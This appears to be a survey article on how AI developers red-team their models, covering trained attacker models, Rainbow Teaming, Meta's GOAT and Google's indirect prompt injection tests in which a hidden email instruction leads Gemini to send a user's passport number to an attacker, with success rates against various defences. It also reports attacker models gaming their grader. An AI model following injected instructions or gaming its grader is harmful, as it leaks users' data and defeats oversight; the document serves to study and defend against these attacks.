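The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 that had no safety training and so would not refuse to attack. For jailbreaks, they made ten attempts at each of 654 goals that the attacker had not seen in training. The table gives averages over three training runs for each trained method. Higher variety scores mean more varied attacks.

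| Attacker | Harmful answers | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only, as in 2022 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with a "curiosity" reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| New method, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| New method, trained on repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

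The new method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. However, the success column counts any answer that the moderation classifier flagged as harmful, even if it didn't meet the attacker's assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether answers met that goal, the rate was 15% for training on single attempts and 3% for training on repeated attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier and ignore their instructions. A developer could use such an attacker to collect varied examples of bad behaviour, but the 79% success rate would be weak evidence of whether the model would help with a particular crime.

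The result is more convincing for indirect prompt injection, where the attack is hidden in material the model reads. Most of the goals were harmless, such as making the model include a certain phrase, because following any hidden instruction counts as a failure. The researchers trained the attacker on injections in web pages, then tested it on 1,102 new goals with injections hidden in the output of software tools. An attacker that was only prompted succeeded 2% of the time. Training on single attempts raised this to 32%, and training on repeated attempts raised it to 42%, or 35% with the reward for style. No general classifier can recognise a successful injection, so success was measured only by the assigned goal, and training could not shift the attacker towards a different one.

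Beutel and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between training runs, and that an attacker may earn its reward by fooling the grader instead of the target. The second risk exists in any system that uses the same automatic grader to train the attacker and to score its attacks.

OpenAI did not present the method as a release test. GPT-4 Turbo was already on the market. OpenAI writes that it uses manual, automated and mixed methods on new systems, but its announcement names no model tested with this attacker before release. OpenAI says in the GPT-4o card that its tests came from the red teamers' data and older data sets. OpenAI's much later GPT-Red is an attacker of the same type.

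### Llama 3: machine-written attacks for training and for testing

Meta used automated attacks both to test Llama 3 and to add to its safety training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta bought most of this training data from vendors, whose workers wrote it. Meta then used language models to produce more adversarial prompts, partly with a method called Rainbow Teaming.

Rainbow Teaming fills a grid. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives an example in which one side of the grid lists categories of risk, such as criminal planning, and the other lists styles of attack. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

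1. The program picks a prompt from the grid.
2. It picks a cell for a new prompt, which may have a different risk, a different style or both.
3. A language model rewrites the old prompt to suit the new cell.
4. The target answers, and a judge model decides whether the new prompt should replace the one already in the cell.

The search works because a prompt that succeeds for one type of crime often needs only small changes to succeed for another. A single run can yield hundreds of prompts. But people have to choose the categories in advance, so the search cannot discover types of risk they didn't list. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) adds that the method needs a lot of computing power and is poorly suited to finding a prompt for one specific harmful act.

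This is level 4 on the five-level scale because the target's answers help determine which prompts are kept. But Meta used the prompts to train Llama 3 to behave better, so they are not evidence of how well it behaves.

Meta's fixed tests used more than 4,000 human-written prompts for each language or capability. Some were adversarial and others were borderline, meaning they sounded dangerous but deserved an answer. Meta could therefore report both how often the model broke the rules and how often it refused without good reason. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Adding Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts and answers, cut violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Meta kept the prompts private and acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the figures.

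Meta also found that safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages. It had native speakers write many of the foreign-language prompts and supplemented them with translations of the English tests. OpenAI's better results from converting text to speech therefore don't show that other conversions will work as well.

The second use of automation was in red teaming. Meta's red team included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning and the content problems of particular countries. In English conversations, the team also used automation similar to PAIR, a published method in which an attacker model reads each reply and rewrites its prompt. This is a clear 2024 example of a developer testing a model with an adaptive attacker before release. Meta applied the automation to "some techniques and risk categories" but didn't name them or give a success rate, so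 it is unknown how much the automation added to what people found. For child safety, Meta describes sessions run by experts.

The team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single prompts, and that mixing languages made violations more likely. Meta used these findings to update both its fixed tests and its training data. This makes good use of each finding, but it can weaken the next test unless the developer keeps the test prompts separate from the training prompts.

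Several other tests used fixed prompts or models in place of people. Prompt injections succeeded 21.7% of the time against the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The same model complied with 10.4% of prompts to run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In a phishing test, Llama 3 tried to trick a simulated victim, and a judge model decided whether it succeeded. The 70-billion model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the larger one in 14%. The 70-billion model also played the victim and the judge, which may partly explain this unexpected result.

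### Asking whether the model helps an attacker

Meta relied on uplift studies with human participants to assess the most serious weapons risks. These studies measure how much a model adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. They test capability, but in 2024 they were often the main evidence about biological and chemical weapons risks.

To test whether Llama 3 helped people carry out cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Everyone attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3. Neither group did significantly better with the model. The lack of improvement is a little more persuasive because everyone used the model second, so practice should have made it look more useful than it was. However, if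 the second challenge was slightly harder, that would have made the model look less useful.

To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta had teams of two spend six hours planning a fictitious one. Some teams had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. Separately, some teams could use only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 and judged the risk from release to be low. It mentions a calculation to ensure it had enough participants but does not give the number of teams, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

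Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reports a similar trial. One group used Google to answer questions relevant to biological weapons, and others had Claude 3. Anthropic had decided to review the model more closely if it raised the accuracy of people below expert level by more than 25%. A version of Claude without safeguards saved some time and gave what Anthropic believed was a minor gain in accuracy. The version with safeguards did neither. Anthropic placed Claude 3 at level 2 of its safety scale, meaning it had found no sign of catastrophic risk. By 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1 capabilities" under newer rules for chemical and biological misuse.

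### Claude 3 and 3.5: people attack, fixed sets compare

Anthropic's staff and outside testers attacked Claude 3 across more than a dozen areas of the company's usage policy. The card gives figures for one exercise, in which testers used images and text in conversations about subjects such as fraud, weapons and child safety. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model, responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts, and the mid-sized Sonnet to 375, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the harmless answers were still poor because the model had misread the image or not noticed that it was harmful. Anthropic intended the exercise partly as a baseline for later models, which is the first step towards a repeatable test.

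The repeatable tests in the card came from other sources. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, some of them toxic. XSTest contains about 200 harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. Anthropic also used customer complaints to build its own set of harmless questions that Claude 2.1 had wrongly refused. Because those questions were chosen from Claude 2.1's failures, any later model will tend to look better on them. Anthropic scored the answers with a model grader and a simple search for the wording of a refusal.

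Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, reuses the public sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly refused 96.4% of the toxic WildChat prompts, compared with 92.0% for Claude 3 Opus. It wrongly refused 1.7% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 8.3% for Opus. In March, Anthropic had reported 9% for Opus on XSTest. The difference doesn't affect the comparison, but it shows that even a fixed test can give slightly different numbers for the same model.

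The addendum also mentions "automated tests of CBRN knowledge" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). These tests measured the model's knowledge and did not involve automated attacks. Anthropic had the UK's AI Safety Institute test a near-final version before release, but the addendum includes none of the institute's results. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for the next generation, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, added safety tests for models that use computers and write code.

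### Google keeps some tests away from the developers

Reusing prompts for both training and testing is a problem for all these companies, and Google's general guidance for AI developers offers a partial remedy. Google distinguishes red teaming by specialists from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs at major milestones. That group strictly controls the test data and shares only high-level conclusions, so developers can learn that a model is weak in some area but can't train it on the test prompts. This makes a good score more believable, but it also makes each weakness harder to fix.

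In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (April 2024), Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues shared elements of Google DeepMind's approach to safety evaluation, which they called "a critical but developing field". Beutel and colleagues cite the Gemini 1.5 report as one of two works from this period that mention generating indirect prompt injections, though they believe their own paper was the first to offer an automated method.

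## Google and Meta from 2025: automated attackers in Gemini and Llama testing

Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used an adaptive attacker to test Llama 3, but published no success rate. Google's technical report of July 2025, *Gemini 2.5*, describes the attackers Google used and gives results for several models. One programme searches for answers that break Google's content rules or fail to help the user, and a separate one tests whether instructions hidden in an email can make Gemini leak private information.

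Google released a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro while the model was still a preview. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, criticized the card for being late and lacking key safety results, such as details of red teaming. The July report later supplied many of the missing results.

### Populations of attackers

Google treats the first programme as a game between a population of attacker models and the Gemini model under test. It works roughly as follows:

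1. The attackers receive an objective, such as an answer that breaks a given policy, and a seed to start from.
2. They write to Gemini in ordinary language. They see its answers but have no access to its internal workings.
3. Judge models score each exchange, for example against a set of written policies.
4. The attackers use the scores to improve their next attacks.

A seed may be a policy guideline, a topic in the news or a previously escalated problem. Human experts supply some of the policies, and Gemini drafts others, which people review before use. The news topics are a sensible addition because an attacker that started only from old failures would probably keep testing the same areas.

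The attackers are prompted Gemini models, and the judges are also Gemini models, some of them fine-tuned for the job. The method probably belongs at level 4 of the five-level scale because Google calls the attackers "prompted" models, although it also describes the scores as a reward signal, which might suggest that it trains them. Using one family of models for attacker, judge and target is risky because the judge may miss the same types of dangerous answer that the target fails to recognise, and the attackers then get no reward for finding more of them.

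Google reports that the system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, covering tone and neutrality as well as rule-breaking. Google publishes failure rates for "dangerous content" and helpfulness violations. Dangerous content includes promoting suicide and giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Helpfulness violations are answers that fail the user, such as needless refusals.

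| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Flash 1.5 | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Flash 2.0 | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Flash 2.5 | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| Pro 1.5 | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Pro 2.5 | 6.1% | 24.3% |

Both rates fell from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google's smaller, faster Flash models, the rate for dangerous content fell with version 2.0 and then rose slightly with 2.5. Google emphasizes the helpfulness figures, which improved with every generation.

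A user can't tell from these percentages how likely a dangerous answer is, because Google doesn't say what they are percentages of, how many attempts were made or how long the conversations were. The comparison between models is fair only if they all faced equally strong attackers, which Google doesn't confirm. Of the six types of content that Google prohibits, it gives a figure only for dangerous content. It gives none for child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material or medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

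Even so, the attackers measured a much larger improvement between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro than Google's fixed tests did. Google reports that policy violations on fixed English prompts fell by 0.9%, while the attackers' success rate for dangerous content fell by 19 percentage points. The fixed test covers more policies, which may explain part of the gap. Google also turns the failures its attackers find into new tests and training data, so later models may do better partly because they have trained on similar attacks.

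People did much of the testing for the most severe risks. Specialists judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to open-ended questions, some of them adversarial, about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Outside groups also tested for chemical, cybersecurity and societal risks, and for risks from autonomous systems. These groups chose their own methods and could turn off the safety filters. They tested a May 2025 preview rather than the final version, and had not tested the Flash models when Google published the report.

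### An attack hidden in an email

The second programme concerns indirect prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) explains the method in much more detail than the Gemini report. The company's staff found the first successful injections by hand, but the team soon decided that people could not keep up with the pace of new models and the randomness of their answers.

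In the main scenario, a user's conversation with Gemini contains private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which comes from an attacker and contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the passport number to the attacker's address. Another version uses a shared calendar event. A program can check whether the private information left the conversation, so this test depends far less on a grader's judgement than a test for dangerous content.

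The attacker has to write one text that works on many users without knowing their secrets. For a hidden text x, the success rate is

ASR(x) = (1/N) × Σ A(x, uᵢ, dᵢ).

N is the number of test conversations, uᵢ is what the user has written in conversation i, and dᵢ is the private information in it. A equals 1 if Gemini sends dᵢ to the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. An attack program adjusts x to raise this average on one set of invented conversations. The researchers then test the result on 500 others and publish the rate for the best text each program found. A rate of 70% therefore means that Gemini sent the attacker the private information in 350 of the 500 conversations when a single text was used in all of them.

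Three programs search for such texts, all by revising their attempts in response to the target:

- Actor Critic uses one model to propose a text and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply.
- Beam Search starts with a plain request and adds random fragments, keeping those that raise the probability.
- TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, tries many versions in ordinary language and drops the weaker ones. It sees only Gemini's answers, so it needs the least access.

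Shi and colleagues first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against prompt injection. They created 12 scenarios by varying the private information, the format of the hidden text and the tool. In every scenario, at least one attack program succeeded more than 70% of the time, and building a highly successful attack cost less than $10. The researchers tested the model alone, without the further protections in Google's products.

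### Why fixed attacks can mislead

The team then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario. In the fixed test, the programs developed attacks against the undefended model, and the researchers replayed them with each defence in place. In the adaptive test, the programs developed new attacks with the defence already in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three programs.

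| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections, placed before the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers throughout the untrusted text ("spotlighting") | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| A warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| A filter for improbable wording | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks for an attack itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
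| A second model compares the answer with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| A second model compares the answer with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Results for single programs show the danger of fixed tests more clearly. Spotlighting cut the success rate of Actor Critic's old attacks to 18.0%, but when Actor Critic could adapt its attacks using feedback from the defended model, it succeeded 82.4% of the time. The defence had made particular wordings fail, but Gemini could still mistake untrusted text for an instruction, so the program could search for other wordings that worked.

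Adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of program and defence. They did worse in the other eight, even though an adaptive attacker has more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the program a poor signal to follow, which misdirects its search even though the model is still vulnerable. The comparison with the retrieved text may be an example, since it held adaptive attacks to 14.8% but let through 68.2% of Actor Critic's fixed ones. A low success rate for adaptive attacks can therefore also be misleading, so it is safer to run both tests and rely on the higher rate.

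Two defences, the warning after the retrieved text and the comparison with the user's request, remained effective in both tests. Shi and colleagues caution that these may be too closely tailored to their simple scenario, because the attack requires only one extra action from Gemini. The warning also instructs Gemini not to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wants to share it.

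### Training Gemini on the attacks

Google used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5. A fourth program generated thousands of variations of the hidden texts that had succeeded. The team paired these with safe answers, in which Gemini did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. It then fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The training included attacks through email but not through the calendar, so the calendar scenario tests whether the training also worked on a new tool. The table compares the Flash models on attacks targeting a passport number.

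| Attack program | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%. Their figures show that this means 47 percentage points, with individual reductions ranging from 5 to 99 points. A real attacker would choose the most effective program available, which for the calendar is TAP. It still succeeded 94.6% of the time, so the training gave little protection there. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole change.

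The team also ran a fixed test, replaying 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. The adaptive test is also limited, because the same three programs supplied the starting attacks for training and then ran the evaluation. Its results therefore don't show how Gemini 2.5 would fare against a held-out attacker, meaning one whose attacks played no part in its training.

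Adding the warning to the trained model cut TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had limited TAP's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. These results support the researchers' view that training should be one layer of protection among several. They also argue that the training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general usefulness, citing its high score on a public chatbot ranking. A comparison with the same model without the training would be stronger evidence.

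The Gemini report also gives results for the Pro models in the email scenario. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Beam Search succeeded 63.8% of the time, Actor Critic 61.4% and TAP 30.8%. Google concludes that Pro is less resilient than Flash because its greater capabilities limit what the defences can do. Beam Search and Actor Critic succeeded more often against Pro, but TAP succeeded more often against Flash. Pro is still less resilient if the attacker can choose the best program for each model, with success rates of 63.8% against Pro and 53.6% against Flash. All three rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were at least 35 points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

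In an earlier generation, the more capable model was more vulnerable to one of the three attack programs. TAP's success rate rose from 82.2% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 98.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two programs became less effective. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Google did not add the training against injections until Gemini 2.5.

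### GOAT, Meta's conversational attacker

Meta's best-known attacker works through a conversation, while Google's injection programs look for a single text to plant. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues introduced the attacker, called the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* in October 2024, and Meta named it in connection with Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers reasoned that ordinary users who try to get around a chatbot's rules rephrase, push back and borrow tricks they have seen online, and rarely polish a single prompt.

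GOAT automates this with a language model that has learned to be helpful whether or not a request is safe. It has had no special training in red teaming. Its instructions contain a harmful goal and descriptions of seven known techniques, which fall into three classes: controlling how the answer begins, mixing the harmful request with safe ones, and setting it in fiction. At each turn, the attacker does four things:

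1. It notes how the target responded to the last message.
2. It considers how far the conversation has moved towards the goal.
3. It chooses a technique, or a combination of several.
4. It writes the next message.

The target receives only the message. Its reply goes back to the attacker, and the loop repeats for up to five turns. A separate judge model then checks whether any of the target's replies was unsafe. This method is level 4 on the five-level scale, the same level as the PAIR-like automation Meta had used on Llama 3.

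Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They ran ten conversations per goal and counted the goal as achieved if at least one conversation produced an unsafe reply. GOAT achieved 97% of the goals against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. Its lowest score was 85%, against the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

These rates reflect many attempts at each goal. Ten conversations of five turns give the target up to 50 chances to fail, and the judge as many chances to make a mistake. Pavlova and colleagues note that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a violation. Their main aim was to compare methods under the same conditions.

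The researchers compared GOAT with Crescendo, an earlier method that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. GOAT beat Crescendo on every target, both in a single conversation and in ten. Both methods used the same attacker model and were limited to five turns, which the researchers chose to suit the target with the shortest context window. That limit probably put Crescendo at a disadvantage, because a gradual method needs more turns.

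In successful attacks on Llama 3.1, GOAT usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques by the final turn. It did much better with several turns than with one, so single-prompt tests would have missed many of the failures. This fits what Meta's human testers had found with Llama 3.

Pavlova and colleagues see GOAT as a way to cover known risks at scale so that human testers can explore new ones. This seems fair, since all seven techniques came from human testing or published research, and GOAT can combine them in new ways but has no mechanism for adding a new one. The published rates show that the method works, but they don't indicate how well Llama 4 resisted it, because the tests predate Llama 4 and the Llama targets were small models.

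### Gemini 3 and after

Google published two documents on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it includes more essential information than previous model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment.

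Unlike the Gemini 2.5 report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card (2026) does not mention automated red teaming or prompt injection, and it gives no attack success rate. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach, and model cards are usually shorter than technical reports, so these omissions are not evidence that Google had stopped the work. But the card does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro resists hidden instructions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

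The card does report automated evaluations, which Google DeepMind distinguishes from human evaluation and red teaming. The card gives each result only as a change from Gemini 3 Pro. The English text score moved by 0.10% and the multilingual score by 0.11% in the same direction, while the score for questions about images moved by 0.33% in the opposite direction. Google concludes that the new model is safer overall. However, the card doesn't make clear which direction is better for each score, and readers can't tell whether such small changes matter without the underlying rates.

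Specialist teams outside the model's development group also attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro by hand. Google reports that the model met its launch thresholds for child safety and performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro on content safety overall, but gives no numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, calls the card "thin" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, also places its section on human red teaming after the automated evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August 2026, repeats the statement that its development results are not red teaming, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the evaluation approach. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the company's testing, including for agents, as "both scaled evaluations and red teaming", but this only asserts that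 the testing took place.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, shows an update to that model's card on 13 October. The list's Gemini section has 16 cards dated 2026, including this one. Given that pace, Google understandably refers back to earlier cards instead of describing its methods each time, but a reader may have to go through several documents to find out how Google tested one model.

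### Muse Spark

Meta replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively before release, under an updated safety framework (Fortune, 2026). It also promised a series of safety reports that would describe its testing methods, any shortcomings in its evaluations and what it had done about them.

Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) twenty days after the launch, listing its red-teaming team among the authors. Meta concluded that its layered protections reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release in its assistant, Meta AI, but acknowledged room for improvement.

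One of Meta's tests was PropensityBench, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Researchers at the university developed the test with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. It places a model in complex, high-stakes scenarios. Outsiders can examine a named test of known origin more easily than a private set of prompts.

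In June 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant of Muse Spark with the same protections as the original. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites the model's high refusal scores on benchmarks about hazardous work in chemistry and biology. Such benchmarks normally use fixed prompts, not an adaptive attacker.

Resistance to attack became more important with the next version, because the case for releasing it depended on how well its protections stood up to people and programs trying to get past them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, states that the model reached the "high risk" threshold of the company's framework before Meta applied its protections, though not for loss of control. Meta reports that it validated several layers of protection and that they reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every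 area. It could not have relied on such layers with Llama 2, which people ran on their own computers.

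## Anthropic from 2025: repeated automated attacks on agents and safeguards

Anthropic tests Claude for prompt injection, the weakness Google found in Gemini, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page take over a model that is working for a user. It added safety tests for agents with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its prompt-injection tests have kept largely the same form since at least the Opus 4.5 card later that year. For these tests, Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, and ran adaptive attacks on Claude across several "surfaces", its word for the settings in which the model works. In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, the surfaces were coding, web browsing and computer use, in which Claude operates a screen, mouse and keyboard.

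Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### Two ways to attack an agent

The benchmark tests every model on the same hidden instructions, which people found earlier, so it is level 2 on the five-level scale. The adaptive attacker revises its instructions after seeing what the agent does, so it is level 4.

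The benchmark makes it easier to compare models, though later models may have trained on similar attacks. The adaptive test more closely resembles what a determined criminal would do. Its result depends on how good the attacker is, so if a developer improves its attacker between two system cards, the newer model may look worse.

The cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, from May and June 2026, add a live bug bounty covering several surfaces. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. This is level 1 testing, though some participants probably use their own software.

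Anthropic discloses more about these tests than its competitors do. VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.6 card with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI published benchmark scores but did not break them down by surface or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google reported only improvements over earlier models.

### The effect of more attempts

The figures below come from three summaries of Anthropic's system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the Opus 5 card of July 2026, and Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, covers the Fable 5 card of June. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary, gives approximate readings for Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

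| Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, 19 scenarios | 1 | Opus 4.6: about 18%; Sonnet 4.6: about 14%; Mythos Preview: 0.1% |
| The same benchmark | 100 | Mythos Preview: near zero |
| Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark | 15 | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Fable 5: 2.8%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8: 2.09%; Fable 5: 0.41% |

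The first and third rows appear to be different benchmarks, so the figures of 18% and 2% probably don't show a steady fall. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5's result the lowest yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, which would make no sense if Mythos Preview had already scored close to zero on the same test.

On the first benchmark, comparing the models at a single attempt probably understates how much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, if the summary's readings are right. An attacker's chance of at least one success can't fall as attempts increase, so the rate for Opus 4.6 over 100 attempts must be at least 18% and is probably much higher, while Mythos Preview reportedly stayed near zero.

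Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 score about the same on the second benchmark. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet their scores differ by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance or an effect of Fable's extra safeguards. Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by only 0.6 points. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is larger, so it is more convincing.

The coding figures are harder to interpret. A rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario could mean that the attacker succeeded at least once in 0.41% of scenarios, or that 0.41% of all its attempts succeeded. The second reading is more likely, because a single set of scenarios would need to contain nearly 1,500 to produce both 0.41% and 2.09%.

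If the figures do count attempts, Fable 5's 0.41% is an average of 0.82 successes per 200 attempts at a scenario. The attacker might have succeeded in as few as 0.41% of scenarios, if every attempt in those worked, or in as many as 82%, if each success came in a different scenario. Opus 4.8's 2.09% is about four successes per 200 attempts, so the attacker could have succeeded at least once in every scenario. Fable 5 looks about five times as resistant as Opus 4.8, but the percentages alone don't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

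Anthropic's own summary is more restrained, describing Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as about as vulnerable to attack as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It says Mythos 5 scored between the two on coding and computer-use safety tests. If those tests include the adaptive coding test, Mythos Preview was slightly more resistant on it than Mythos 5.

### What safeguards add to a browsing agent

A browsing agent reads pages that anyone can write, including attackers. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browsing agent, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards. With Auto Mode, a setting in products such as Claude Cowork, no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios.

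According to The Decoder, Auto Mode has two layers. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and the other blocks dangerous actions by the agent. If the first layer missed one attack in ten, the second missed one in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, one attack in fifty would get past both. An attacker who knew about the layers would look for texts that evade both, so the real rate could be higher.

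It therefore matters whether the attacker could adapt while both layers were running. Google's tests showed that replaying attacks developed against an undefended model can give misleading results. Even with an adaptive attacker, zero failures in 129 scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

The figures without safeguards probably count attempts as well, because no whole number of failures in 129 scenarios gives 3.7%, or the 0.93% reported for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is smaller than Opus 5, but attacks in this test succeeded about a quarter as often against it. Opus 5 nevertheless had the best score on Gray Swan's second benchmark, so the benchmark ranking could mislead a company choosing a model for a browsing agent, especially if the company builds its own agent without Auto Mode.

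Opus 5's zero attack success rate applies only to one set of scenarios in Anthropic's own products, so The Decoder's headline goes too far in suggesting that the model "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser. The same article notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection might never be completely solved.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its system card, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

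### Chemical and biological weapons: people and classifiers

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

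The Opus 5 card's "automated evaluations" for both thresholds are capability tests, not automated red teaming. They give the model scientific problems, such as designing RNA sequences.

Anthropic's other evidence comes largely from people, including uplift trials, red teaming by outside experts and third-party assessments, though it may skip the most laborious work for models that do not advance the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a November 2026 exercise with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

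These figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, although the first is only the participants' opinion. The work itself was less impressive, with no report scoring higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold.

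Because these tests can't rule out that a model would help an amateur, Anthropic relies on safeguards. For models it treats as CB-1, these include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, threat intelligence, quick responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty to encourage outsiders to attack the classifiers and report what they find. Anthropic believes these measures together make catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities "low but still not negligible".

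A bounty suits this type of risk better than an attack success rate. The most worrying result would be a universal jailbreak, which works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. One such jailbreak could defeat the system even if 99.99% of other attempts had failed.

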